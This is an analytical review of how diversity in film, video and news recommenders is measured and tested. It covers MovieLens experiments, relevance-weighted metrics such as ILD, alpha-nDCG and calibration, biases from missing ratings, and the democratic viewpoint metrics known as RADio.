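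When MovieLens, a film recommendation site, let its users switch between algorithms, 25% of them did. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues report that the algorithms produced measurably different lists, but these differences did not directly predict which algorithm users settled on.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Optimizing For?*, surveyed 445 active MovieLens users about six algorithms. Four were deep learning models, and the other two were older methods, singular value decomposition (SVD) and user-based collaborative filtering. Each person judged four lists of twelve films on five-point scales. These are the average answers.

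| Algorithm | Diversity | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | 4.00 | 3.01 | 3.16 |
| SSE-PT (deep learning) | 3.97 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| SVD | 3.96 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| BERT4Rec (deep learning) | 3.66 | 2.81 | 3.12 |
| NCF (deep learning) | 3.66 | 3.21 | 3.46 |
| GLocal-K (deep learning) | 3.43 | 2.88 | 3.14 |

Two of the three algorithms with the most diverse lists left people clearly less satisfied than NCF, whose lists seemed less diverse. Across the six algorithms, satisfaction correlated at 0.96 with perceived accuracy but only 0.14 with perceived diversity. Six algorithms are too few to make these figures precise, but the gap between them is large.

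Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a lack of diversity lowers satisfaction. They base this on a path analysis, which estimates how strongly each answer influences the others. In their model, perceived diversity raises perceived accuracy, transparency and trust, and those three account for 55% of the variation in satisfaction.

The conclusion may be right, but the researchers had to assume the order of causes to estimate how strong the effect was. Someone who likes a list may rate it highly on everything, including diversity, and the answers would then correlate in much the same way even if diversity had no effect. When users described in their own words what they wanted from a recommender, 52 mentioned only accuracy, 54 wanted accuracy with novelty, and 12 wanted accuracy with diversity.

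### A field experiment on MovieLens

Surveys record people's opinions of a list but not how they use it over several months. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) studied this with 1,859 active users of the live MovieLens site.

They first interviewed 17 users. Twelve of 16 said they had felt pigeonholed, meaning the recommendations were too similar to what they had already seen. But of the ten who gave an opinion on this, six were neutral and only one called it a bad experience.

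The researchers then sorted all the site's films into 24 clusters using descriptive tags. One group of users got an extra row of "broad recommendations" at the top of the home page, with films drawn from all 24 clusters. A second group got the row plus a slider with five levels of diversity, and a third got no new interface. The experiment ran for six weeks in late 2022, and the researchers followed everyone for three more months. They analysed users separately according to whether the films they had rated were more or less varied than the median.

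The table compares the users who got the broad row, without the slider, with those who got no new interface.

| | Varied habits: broad row | Varied habits: no change | Narrow habits: broad row | Narrow habits: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films rated, during | 13.4 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Logins per month, during | 11.2 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Logins per month, after | 7.9 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
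| Films added to wishlist per session, after | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Average rating given, after | 2.71 | 2.94 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

People with varied habits rated more films while they had the broad row. Afterwards, they saved fewer films to watch and gave somewhat lower ratings. A team would have kept the row if it measured engagement by the number of ratings, but might have removed it if it counted saved films. For people with narrow habits, logins and saved films both went up.

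People who like variety did worse with more of it, perhaps because their ordinary recommendations were already varied and the extra row mostly added films that suited them less. One user with narrow habits also complained about filler, because many of the broad recommendations had a predicted rating below 3 and were films they would "rather skip".

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Seven logged measures, two periods, two kinds of user and three pairs of interfaces give 84 possible comparisons. The researchers treated *p* < 0.1 as significant, so about eight comparisons would meet that threshold by chance even if the interfaces had no effect. They describe 14 that met it. The extra logins among people with narrow habits are the most secure finding, with *p*-values of 0.01 or less for both interfaces after the experiment. The drop in saved films (*p* = 0.018) is less secure, and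 it is hard to explain because it was largest after the broad row had gone.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of a new feature in the most prominent place on the page. People may have logged in more often because there was something new to look at. The films they then rated were hardly more varied than those rated by users who saw no change.

### Live tests on video platforms

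Platforms can test changes on far more people, but they rarely change variety alone. *NEXT* (2026) reports a test lasting several weeks on a short-video platform with about 100 million users. The new system used a model that interprets video content to suggest what could come next. Watch time rose by 0.53% and "distinct video exposure" by 0.51%, with no significant increase in negative feedback.

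The paper presents the second figure as evidence that users saw a broader set of videos. But someone who watches 0.53% longer will see about 0.5% more videos anyway. If the figure counts videos per user, the number of different videos per minute of watching did not change.

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has reported a clearer gain in variety. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct a bias in training data, which normally records reactions only to videos the old system chose to show. Kuaishou now occasionally shows people a video drawn at random from the full pool of candidates, and trains part of its model on their reactions. In live tests, both long-term engagement and the diversity of users' interests improved significantly.

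This is good evidence that the new system improved the feed, but not that variety caused the improvement. Better predictions could have both made the feed more enjoyable and uncovered more interests. The random videos show that variety can have value that no diversity score measures. Most are probably filler for the person who sees them, and Zhang and colleagues keep them rare to protect short-term engagement, but the system uses them to discover tastes it would otherwise miss.

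*WatchLens* (2026) comes closest to changing variety alone, in a small experiment with 1,000 popular short videos from five categories. While a video played, one group saw recommendations from its category and the other saw an even mix of all five. People with the mixed list returned to the home feed more often, but the two groups left the platform at similar rates.

So people with the mixed list probably went straight on to another recommended video less often. Variety would look harmful if a team measured how often the list led to another video, but harmless if it measured how many people left. The mix also didn't account for personal taste, so a user who cared about two of the five categories got mostly videos from categories they didn't care about.

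### Does satisfaction peak at a moderate level of variety?

Ziegler and colleagues expected satisfaction to rise and then fall as λ increased. An invented example can illustrate a good argument for this. Suppose a user is shown a list of ten football clips, each of which adds 0.9 to the list's value for them. The best clip on another subject adds 0.8, the best on a third 0.7, and the best on a fourth 0.6. The user also enjoys variety for its own sake, but each new subject adds less of this enjoyment than the last.

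| Swap for a football clip | Relevance lost | Value of the added variety | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new subject | 0.1 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Second new subject | 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Third new subject | 0.3 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The list is best after two swaps. A list that already contained those two clips would get worse with any further swap. So we should expect a peak only for lists that start out too narrow. That would fit the BookCrossing result if the item-based lists were the more repetitive ones, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected. It would also fit the MovieLens experiment, where people with narrow habits gained the most.

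There is little direct evidence for a peak. The item-based book lists show one at λ = 0.4, but Ziegler and colleagues tested no value between 0 and 0.3, and the differences near the peak were small, so the true peak could be well below 0.4. The film survey by Lathia and colleagues also seems to show one, since people preferred a list that was 70% new to both an unchanging list and an entirely new one. But the entirely new list consisted of random films, so its low ratings may reflect poor relevance and obscurity instead of too much change.

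The MovieLens slider is only weak evidence that users want a moderate level of variety. When Sun and colleagues asked its users for their preferred level from 1 to 5, the average was 3.2, both for people with varied habits and for people with narrow ones. But the slider started at 3 in every session, so many people may have left it there. The average could also be 3.2 if some people wanted level 1 and others wanted level 5. And users with the plain broad row, which was fixed at level 5, reported slightly higher satisfaction than users with the slider.

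Even a well-established peak in one system would not show where to set λ in another. The BookCrossing procedure combined ranks from a pool of 50 books, while the MovieLens slider selected clusters of films, so 0.4 on one scale has no equivalent on the other. The finding that book lists improved when about three books in ten changed is a little more useful, but none of these experiments covered music playlists or social feeds, so it is unknown whether the same proportion would suit them. A reader chooses from a list of ten books perhaps once a month, while someone scrolling through short videos may see ten in a few minutes and can skip a bad one with almost no effort.

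### The dispute over engagement

People who favour variety often argue that engagement figures are biased against it. *NEXT* makes this argument about tests on past data, where a sensible suggestion that the user has never seen counts as a miss. Short live tests may have a similar bias, because the harm from repetition takes time to appear. In the survey by Lathia and colleagues, the fixed list was rated about 0.2 stars lower than the changing one in the first week, but about 0.8 lower in the fifth.

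The opposite worry is that a team can use expected long-term benefits to excuse a worse feed. If users click less after a change, the team can say that users are discovering new interests and that the benefit will come later. This is sometimes true, but the team could say the same if its recommendations had simply become worse. The claim deserves little weight unless the team says in advance which measure should improve and by when.

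Correlations between variety and retention don't show whether a more varied feed is better. Zhang and colleagues show that Kuaishou users with more interests are more likely to keep using the app, and take this as a reason to preserve diverse interests. They count a category as an interest when a user has given enough positive feedback in it over seven days. Someone who watches for two hours a day has far more chances to give that feedback than someone who watches for five minutes, and is also more likely to come back next week. The correlation would therefore appear even if variety had no effect on retention.

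Retention can also rise without the feed getting better. A person who can't find anything to watch may log in more often to keep looking, which the platform will record as higher retention. Saved films and ratings help to distinguish this from a real improvement, and in the MovieLens experiment these measures varied with users' habits. Users with narrow habits logged in more often and also seem to have saved more films. Among users with varied habits, those with the broad row saved 0.25 fewer films per session than the comparison group during the experiment and 0.36 fewer in the three months after it.

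## Measures that count only variety among wanted items

The toddlers' cartoon raised the intra-list distance (ILD) of the crime list because ILD does not measure relevance. The obvious fix is to weight the distance between two items by how much the user wants both.

Vargas and Castells (2011), in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, built a general framework on this idea. They assume that people use every item that they see and like, and no others. The score of a list is then

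$$\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{disc}(k)\; r_k\; \mathrm{nov}(k)}{\sum_k \mathrm{disc}(k)}$$

where disc(*k*) is the chance that the user gets as far as position *k*, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the user wants the item there, and nov(*k*) is how much that item differs from some reference set. If the reference set is the user's history, the formula measures novelty. If it is the previous list, the formula measures change over time, and if it is the rest of the same list, it measures diversity. In one of their experiments, the user has an 85% chance of moving on from each item to the next, so only 23% of users reach the tenth.

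### The cartoon again

For simplicity, suppose the user looks at the whole list. Weight each distance by the product of the two items' relevances, *r<sub>i</sub>r<sub>j</sub>*, and add up the results. To turn the sum into an average, we have to divide it by something, and there are two natural choices:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j\, d(i,j)}{\text{number of pairs}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j\, d(i,j)}{\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j}$$

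Vargas and Castells use a mixture of the two. They take each item's average distance to the others, weighted by the others' relevance, and multiply it by the item's own relevance. They then add up the results for all items and divide by the length of the list. All three versions equal ordinary ILD when every item has relevance 1.

| Version | A1, A2, A3, B | A1, A2, B, X (cartoon) | Relevance X needs to raise the score |
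|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by number of pairs | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Vargas and Castells | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Divide by total weight | 0.48 | 0.61 | None |

Dividing by the number of pairs, rather than by the total weight, fixes the measure. The cartoon's three pairs carry only 5% of the total weight, so dividing by that weight gives the list almost the same score as the two crime films and the documentary would get alone. Those three items would score 0.58, which is higher than the original list's score because one of the repetitive crime films is gone. When we divide by the number of pairs, the cartoon's pairs count in full in the denominator but add almost nothing to the sum, so the average falls.

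A team can therefore truthfully say that it weights distance by relevance while using a measure that filler can raise. The last column of the table shows how much protection each version gives. Replacing a crime film of relevance 0.9 with an item at distance 1 from everything raises the score if the new item's relevance is above 0.35, 0.11 or 0, depending on the version.

Relevance weighting does not correct for repetition. If the user wants every song equally, the playlist of two identical ballads and two identical dance tracks still scores higher than the evenly spaced one.

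### What changed in the experiments

Vargas and Castells took the best 500 items from a standard recommender, re-ranked them in several ways, and scored the top 50 with and without relevance weighting. They used film ratings from MovieLens and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. IA-Select, in the last row, is meant to cover each of a user's interests.

| Re-ranking | Films, ILD | Films, weighted | Music, ILD | Music, weighted |
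|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | 0.047 | 0.886 | 0.252 |
| Random | 0.728 | 0.012 | 0.932 | 0.134 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 0.719 | 0.051 | 0.917 | 0.236 |
| IA-Select | 0.829 | 0.054 | 0.888 | 0.334 |

Random order scores higher than no re-ranking on intra-list diversity (ILD) in both datasets, but it scores lowest in both when the measure is weighted by relevance. The music results are more instructive because the two measures also disagree about real re-ranking methods. Maximal marginal relevance improves ILD but lowers the weighted score, while IA-Select greatly improves the weighted score with no significant effect on ILD.

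This shows that the choice of measure can reverse a decision. The researchers didn't test whether listeners would have preferred the IA-Select lists; they computed relevance from past behaviour and left user tests for later.

### α-nDCG

Clarke, Kolla and colleagues designed a measure for search results that reduces the credit for each further item on the same subject. In *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2008), they start from the point that evaluation measures act as objectives for search systems to optimise, and so have to reflect what users need. Their measure, α-nDCG, is nDCG with a different gain for each item:

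$$\mathrm{gain}(k) = \sum_s J(k,s)\,(1-\alpha)^{c(k,s)}$$

Here *J*(*k*, *s*) is 1 if the item at position *k* is relevant to subject *s* and 0 otherwise, and *c*(*k*, *s*) is the number of earlier items relevant to the same subject. Wu and colleagues interpret α as the probability that a relevance judgement is correct, so (1 − α)<sup>*c*</sup> is the probability that none of the *c* earlier items on a subject met the user's need.

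With α = 0.5, the first crime film has a gain of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The jazz documentary has a gain of 1, and the cartoon, which this user doesn't want, has a gain of 0.

| Order of the list | α-nDCG |
|---|---|
| A1, B, A2, A3 | 1.00 |
| A1, B, A2, X | 0.95 |
| A1, A2, A3, B | 0.94 |
| A1, B, X, A2 | 0.93 |

The cartoon never raises the score, but putting it at the bottom of the list lowers the score very little, because the item it displaces was a third crime film worth only 0.25. A list with the cartoon in last place even scores slightly higher than one with no filler that leaves the documentary until the end. Raising α penalises repetition more heavily, so filler lowers the score even less. At α = 1, a repeat is worth nothing, so replacing it with the cartoon leaves the score unchanged.

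One way to penalize filler more is to account for the user's time. Wu and colleagues describe a measure by Yang and others that does this by subtracting a constant from every item's gain. If the constant is 0.2, the third crime film is worth 0.05 and the cartoon is worth −0.2, both before the discount for position.

### Intent-aware measures

α-nDCG, as defined above, treats a subject that takes up most of a person's viewing like one they watch twice a year. Intent-aware measures weight each subject by how likely the user is to want it. They also come from search, and Vargas, Castells and Vallet (2011), in *Intent-Oriented Diversity in Recommender Systems*, explored how to adapt such ideas to recommendation. The recipe is to take any ordinary relevance measure *M*, compute it once for each subject *s* as if only items on that subject were relevant, and average the results:

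$$M\text{-}\mathrm{IA} = \sum_s p(s)\, M(\text{list} \mid s)$$

Whether this rewards variety depends on *M*. For example, the feed could show the user who wants football on six evenings out of ten and cooking on the other four either ten football clips or a list that alternates between the two subjects, starting with football. This example assumes that there are plenty of clips on both.

| *M* | Ten football clips | Alternating list |
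|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are relevant | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| nDCG | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 / position of the first relevant item | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| At least one relevant item | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The one-subject list scores higher on the share of relevant items and on nDCG, because those measures credit each clip separately. The bottom two measures reward variety because they give little or no credit for further items once the user has found a relevant one. Wu and colleagues list nDCG among the usual choices of *M*, so an "intent-aware" measure doesn't necessarily favour varied lists.

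They also point out that intent-aware scores generally can't reach 1, because no single list is ideal for every intent. The later D-measures avoid this by averaging each item's relevance over the subjects and then computing an ordinary score such as nDCG. The D♯ version adds a weighted term for the share of subjects that the list covers. As Wu and colleagues write it, that term doesn't depend on relevance, so filler can again raise the score. Suppose crime, jazz and cartoons are the only subjects. At equal weights, a list of three crime films and the documentary scores 0.83, and replacing one of the crime films with the cartoon raises the score to 0.92. Counting a subject as covered only when the list includes a wanted item on that subject would fix this.

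### Calibration to past interests

Calibration asks for a list whose mix of subjects matches the mix in the user's history. If *p*(*c*) is the share of category *c* in the history and *q*(*c*) its share in the list, a common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

It is 0 for a perfect match. It is infinite if the list leaves out a category from the history, so in practice one blends a little of *p* into *q*, here 1%.

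Suppose the user's history is three-quarters crime and one-quarter jazz. The list of three crime films and the documentary scores 0. Replacing one crime film with the cartoon gives 0.43, and replacing the documentary with a fourth crime film gives 1.35. Calibration therefore penalises both filler outside the user's interests and the loss of a minor interest. But it compares only categories. Three terrible crime films and a dull jazz documentary also score 0, so calibration must be paired with a measure of each item's relevance.

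Some re-ranking methods build the user's mix of interests into the choice of each item. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *Subprofile-Aware Diversification of Recommendations*, describe one called xQuAD. Its diversity term for a candidate *i* is

$$\sum_a p(a)\; p(i \mid a) \prod_{j \in S} \bigl(1 - p(j \mid a)\bigr)$$

where *p*(*a*) is the share of interest *a* in the user's profile, *S* is the list so far, and *p*(*i* | *a*) is the candidate's share of the relevance of all candidates that match the interest. The product shrinks as the list fills up with items for that interest.

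With the same history, the cartoon scores 0, because cartoons have no share in the profile. But suppose a child's viewing gives cartoons a 20% share, and this cartoon is the only one among the candidates. It then has all the relevance in its category, so *p*(*i* | *a*) is 1 whether its predicted relevance is 0.05 or 0.95. Dividing by total relevance removes the information about quality, as it did with the weighted distances. A variant called RxQuAD avoids this problem by using the probability that the user finds the item relevant.

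Kaya and Bridge's own method replaces genres with subprofiles, which are groups of items the user liked, each representing a separate taste. The method finds these groups from patterns of use, so it needs no labels. On datasets of films, music artists and books, it had the highest precision (the share of recommended items that were relevant) of the methods they compared, and in almost all settings it raised both precision and diversity. However, one of their main diversity measures was α-nDCG, which can rise simply because a list contains more relevant items.

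The main objection to calibration is that it can limit people to their past interests. xQuAD gives no credit for covering an interest missing from the profile, however much the person might enjoy it. The history may also reflect what the old feed showed more than what the person likes. Someone who likes football and cooking equally might click on half of the clips they see on each subject. If 80% of the clips in their feed are about football, 80% of their clicks will be too, and a perfectly calibrated list will also be 80% football. A platform can reduce these problems by giving every subject a small minimum share or by counting recent choices more heavily, but it then has to decide how far to depart from the person's history.

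### Missing relevance data

All these measures require data on what the user wants, but tests on past data usually count unrated items as unwanted, including those the user never saw. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) found that users had not rated 83% of the items in an average top ten on MovieLens data. If ratings were independent of each other, users would have rated both items in only about 3% of pairs. A measure that multiplies two relevances therefore depends on very few pairs, which may be why the weighted scores for films above are so low. Vargas and Castells gave unrated items a small positive relevance so that pairs containing them would still count slightly.

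The missing ratings are not a random sample, because people are much more likely to have rated popular items. Mena-Maldonado and colleagues cite a proof that, for a random split of the ratings, the ranking with the best measured precision at the top position sorts items by

$$(\text{share of raters who like the item}) \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the share of users who rated it. A film that half the users rated and 80% of those liked gets 0.8. A film that 5% of users rated and 90% of those liked gets 0.05, although it is the better bet for a random viewer if the raters are typical. Multiplying relevances roughly squares the popular films' advantage, so a varied list of hits will tend to outscore an equally varied and equally welcome list of obscure films.

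Bellogín, Castells and Cantador show in *Statistical biases in Information Retrieval Metrics for Recommender Systems* that the number of ratings determines the range of common relevance scores so strongly that the values mean little except when compared within one experiment. The same must apply to a diversity score weighted by those scores.

There are several replies, each with a cost:

- **Exploration traffic.** A platform can show some items at random, as Kuaishou does, and learn about relevance from an unbiased sample. But if people want one random video in a hundred, they want both videos in only about one random pair in 10,000.
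- **Corrected estimates.** If the chance of observing a rating is known, each observed rating can count in inverse proportion to it. A film with a 5% chance counts 20 times, and the average comes out right over many repetitions. A pair of such films counts 400 times, however, so a few lucky pairs can dominate the result. No weighting can recover items that nobody had a chance to rate.
- **Explicit ratings.** Researchers can ask people to rate every item in a list, which separates dislike from ignorance. This is expensive, and a rating of a film someone hasn't watched is a guess.

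Recorded dislikes also help, but a measure that counts them is biased against popular items, which collect more dislikes as well as more likes. Mena-Maldonado and colleagues found that the recommenders with the most recorded likes also tended to have the most recorded dislikes. If a diversified list gets more likes and fewer dislikes than the old one, popularity alone can't explain the improvement.

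Leaving unrated items out of the calculation makes the two kinds of measure agree again. Mena-Maldonado and colleagues object that this loses much of the statistical power and no longer tests the real task of choosing from the whole catalogue. Bellogín and colleagues propose two test designs and report that these largely neutralise the biases.

### One score, a floor or two separate values

A team that wants to account for relevance can combine it with diversity in one score, require a minimum relevance, or report the two side by side, but each method makes different problems hard to see.

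A combined score doesn't show how much of its value comes from relevance and how much from variety. Averaged over pairs, the score is 0.36 both for a list whose items all have relevance 0.6 and distance 1 from each other, and for a list whose items have relevance 0.95 and distance 0.4. The first is a very varied list of things the user half wants, and the second is a fairly repetitive list of favourites. The score can also rise because the relevance model improved, and a manager may read this as an increase in variety.

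**A relevance floor** hides differences in relevance among the items that pass. A floor in the selection step keeps the cartoon out of the list, while a floor in the measure only leaves it out of the calculation. With a floor of 0.5 in the measure, the list of three crime films and the documentary has an ILD of 0.50. In the list with the cartoon, only two crime films and the documentary pass, and their ILD is 0.60, so filler has again raised the score.

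Réda and colleagues' "effective diversity" has the same problem. It is the volume spanned by the recommended items whose predicted rating reaches a threshold. If similarity is one minus distance, that volume rises from 0.31 to 0.59 when the cartoon replaces the third crime film. If only one item reaches the threshold, the volume is 1, the highest possible. Anyone who uses such a measure should also report how many items reached the threshold.

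Separate scores for relevance and diversity don't show whether the variety is among the wanted items. Suppose a list has two items the user wants (relevance 1) and two the user doesn't (relevance 0). One pair of items is identical, and every other pair is at distance 1.

| Which two items are identical | Mean relevance | ILD | Weighted distance / number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unwanted ones | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
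| The wanted ones | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |

The two separate values are the same for both lists, although one list offers the user two different things and the other offers the same thing twice. Combining the values afterwards, for instance in a harmonic mean, can't recover this difference.

This is a good reason to report a combined score alongside the separate values instead of choosing between them. *A Comparative Analysis of Cascade Measures for Novelty and Diversity* (Soboroff, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) similarly recommends that search evaluations keep reporting a variety of measures. When the score is an optimiser's objective, dividing by the number of pairs is safer than dividing by the total weight, and a floor in the selection step is easier to explain than either.

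### Adapting the trade-off to each user

People differ in how much variety they want, so a single trade-off weight λ will be too high for some and too low for others. Researchers have tried to set λ automatically. Réda and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Xu and Matsumura that tunes diversity to each user with earlier training data, which a new user doesn't have. They also discuss a 2025 method by Carraro and Bridge that uses a language model to re-rank the list, and object that this gives the designer too little control over the trade-off.

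Their own 2026 method starts each user at λ = 0.5 and adjusts λ after every batch of recommendations based on the user's feedback. They prove that its total shortfall relative to the best fixed λ chosen in hindsight grows only with the square root of the number of batches.

Réda and colleagues tested the adaptive step on one simulated user per dataset, with a model supplying the feedback. For the MovieLens user, λ fell to 0, so the system stopped diversifying. The mean predicted rating rose by 2.5%, from 4.38 to 4.49, and effective diversity fell by 1.3%. They suggest that these users seem to prefer popular films.

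The formula offers a simpler explanation. Apart from a constant factor, the score that the method tries to maximise for each batch works out as

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i \log y_i + \lambda \log V$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the user's feedback on item *i* and *V* is the volume of the batch. For a given batch this is a straight line in λ, so the best fixed value lies at one end of the range unless the two terms are equal. Since *V* is at most 1 in these tests, log *V* is never positive. Ratings above 1 have positive logarithms, so a film recommender with ratings around 4 will always move towards λ = 0, whatever the user thinks of variety.

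The logarithm of feedback between 0 and 1 is negative, which can push λ in the opposite direction. Results on a dataset for finding new uses for drugs fit this account. The best λ in hindsight was 0.90 when the feedback was a probability of success, but 0.01 when the researchers replaced it with outcomes coded 1, 2 and 3. They introduced the codes to simulate noisy feedback, so noise may have contributed to the change, but the new scale would be enough to cause it.

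The regret guarantee still holds, because it concerns how close the method comes to maximising this score. To learn whether a particular person likes variety, a system would have to compare how that person reacts to more and less varied lists of similar relevance.

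## Variety of viewpoints in news and social feeds

Relevance-aware metrics rest on the assumption that the user is the best judge of what belongs in the list, which is reasonable for films but less so for news. Suppose a city council plans to ban cars from the centre. For a resident who reads almost nothing but football news, a story about the plan has a predicted relevance of 0.1. A measure that divides relevance-weighted distance by the number of pairs would penalise the story, as it did the toddlers' cartoon, even though the resident will soon vote on the plan.

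Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it* distinguishes three kinds of diversity: the structure of the media, such as how many publishers exist and who owns them; the variety of the articles; and exposure diversity, which depends on what each person sees. A country can have forty independent newspapers while some readers' feeds draw on only one.

Researchers often argue for exposure diversity but measure something else. In *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?*, Slokom, Daniil and Hollink (2024) are concerned that people see only familiar information or opinions, but they diversify news across 17 topic categories, such as sport and finance. A reader could get articles from all 17 and never see an opposing view. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls measures of this general kind "descriptive"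 and reserves "normative" for measures that serve a democratic aim.

### What different ideas of democracy ask for

A democratic aim has to come from some idea of what citizens need. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, describes liberal, participatory and deliberative recommenders, and briefly discusses critical theories of democracy. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, treat the critical theories as a fourth model. They consider none of the four better than the others and leave the choice to each media company.

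In the liberal model, citizens decide for themselves what they need to know. A football fan can keep reading about football as long as he sees the important issues before an election, whether in the recommender or elsewhere, such as on the front page. Helberger sees some value in filter bubbles under this model because they can help people become experts in a special interest. Her main worries are manipulation, outside influence on the recommender and the concentration of power over opinion.

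The participatory model expects citizens to take an active part in public life. Everyone should hear about the car ban, though in articles that suit their reading level, and the main viewpoints should appear in proportion to their support in society. Such a recommender might nudge someone who reads only celebrity news towards politics. Helberger acknowledges that it is then hard to distinguish informing people from manipulating them.

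A deliberative recommender gives competing views equal space and presents them in a calm tone so that people can weigh them. It also needs personal data, because a view challenges a reader only if it is new to them. For example, someone who has read ten articles in favour of a ban should get the best case against it, but another reader may need the case for it.

According to critical theories, calm debate among equals hides who gets left out. A recommender based on these theories would favour people whom the coverage tends to ignore, perhaps disabled residents who depend on cars, and would include angry views.

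### How the RADio metrics work

The 2020 paper by Vrijenhoek and colleagues also proposed five metrics for checking a recommender against these models. The metrics had different scales, and only one took the order of the list into account. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) gave all five a common formula that compares two distributions, meaning two sets of shares that each add up to 1.

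| Metric | Shares of the list by | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topic, or difficulty of the text | The user's reading history |
| Fragmentation | News event | Another user's list |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | The articles available |
| Representation | Viewpoint | The articles available |
| Alternative voices | Minority or majority speaker | The articles available |

If *Q* is the distribution in the list, *P* is the one for comparison and *H* is entropy, the score is

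$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}}$$

This is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The shares weight each article by 1 divided by its position in the list, so the second article counts half as much as the first and the fourth counts a quarter as much. In a list of four, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 2.08.

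Suppose half of the available articles present party A's view and half present party B's. If each article in the list A, A, B, B is weighted by 1 divided by its rank, party A's articles have 1.5 of the total weight of 2.08, or 72%. Comparing this 72/28 split with the 50/50 split of the available articles gives a score of 0.19. Without the weights, each party has 50% of the list and the score is 0.

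| List, from the top | Score without rank | Score with rank |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0 | 0.19 |
| A, B, B, A | 0 | 0.09 |
| B, A, A, A | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With rank weights, the third list scores almost perfectly because the top position carries 48% of the weight. That score is right if most people stop after one or two articles. But someone who reads all four sees party A's view in three of them, so the weights need to match how people read.

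Whether a high or low score is desirable depends on the model of democracy. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), which extends the 2022 work, lists the targets, where "low" means close to the comparison.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration by difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
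| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

The entries for representation specify *P* as the viewpoints in their existing proportions (the reflective target), in equal proportions, or with the rarest given the most space. Suppose 70% of the available articles favour the car ban, 20% oppose it and 10% report the concerns of disabled residents. If rank is ignored, a list with the same mix scores a perfect 0 against the reflective target and 0.33 against the equal one.

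The 2024 paper tests the metrics on reading data from Microsoft's MSN News. Four neural recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14 for representation, and a random recommender scored 0.26. The random recommender also diverged most on every other metric. A newsroom that treated high divergence as a sign of critical diversity would therefore choose the random recommender, a conclusion that Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject.

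The test can't show how the metrics behave on a large catalogue, because each list rarely had more than 20 candidate articles. On the three metrics that compare a list with the available articles, a full list without rank weights always scores 0 because it contains exactly those articles.

### Meeting a viewpoint target without its purpose

Researchers have documented several weaknesses in these measures. A platform could deliberately exploit these weaknesses, but this is not an established practice.

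If a diversity score ignores rank, a platform can meet a target of equal space for two parties by putting all of one party's articles where few people scroll. Some published scores ignore rank. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) turns off the rank weights, which makes sense there because the system only picks candidates and a later step orders them. The same score would be misleading for a finished feed. In a Facebook field experiment that Ro'ee Levy published in 2021, the algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets with opposing political views, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this to meet a diversity target.

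Weak or hostile coverage of a view can still count toward diversity. Viewpoints are hard to measure, so researchers often count names instead. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of editors who set a target of 50 mentions each for party A and party B. One column that mocks party B and names it 50 times would meet B's target. The 2020 paper acknowledges this problem for alternative voices, where a mention counts even if it is negative or comes from someone else's perspective. A platform could also choose a view's weakest advocates, and none of the five metrics would reveal it, because none measures the quality of an argument.

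Newspapers often print the same news agency report. If a feed shows ten copies from ten papers, its entropy by source is 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten items, although the reader learns nothing after the first. This can happen even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Grouping articles by event would reveal the repetition within one list, but fragmentation compares lists between users. Ten readers who each get a different paper's copy therefore have a fragmentation of 0, which the participatory and deliberative models count as ideal.

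In the 2024 test, the software classed a person in an article as a minority voice if it couldn't match the name to a Wikipedia page, so it would count an unknown executive from the majority population but not a famous minority politician. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this rule greatly oversimplified and say they can't judge the quality of their labelling without correct labels for comparison. A classifier built to detect stance directly could make other errors, such as labelling a quotation or a sarcastic remark as the writer's own view.

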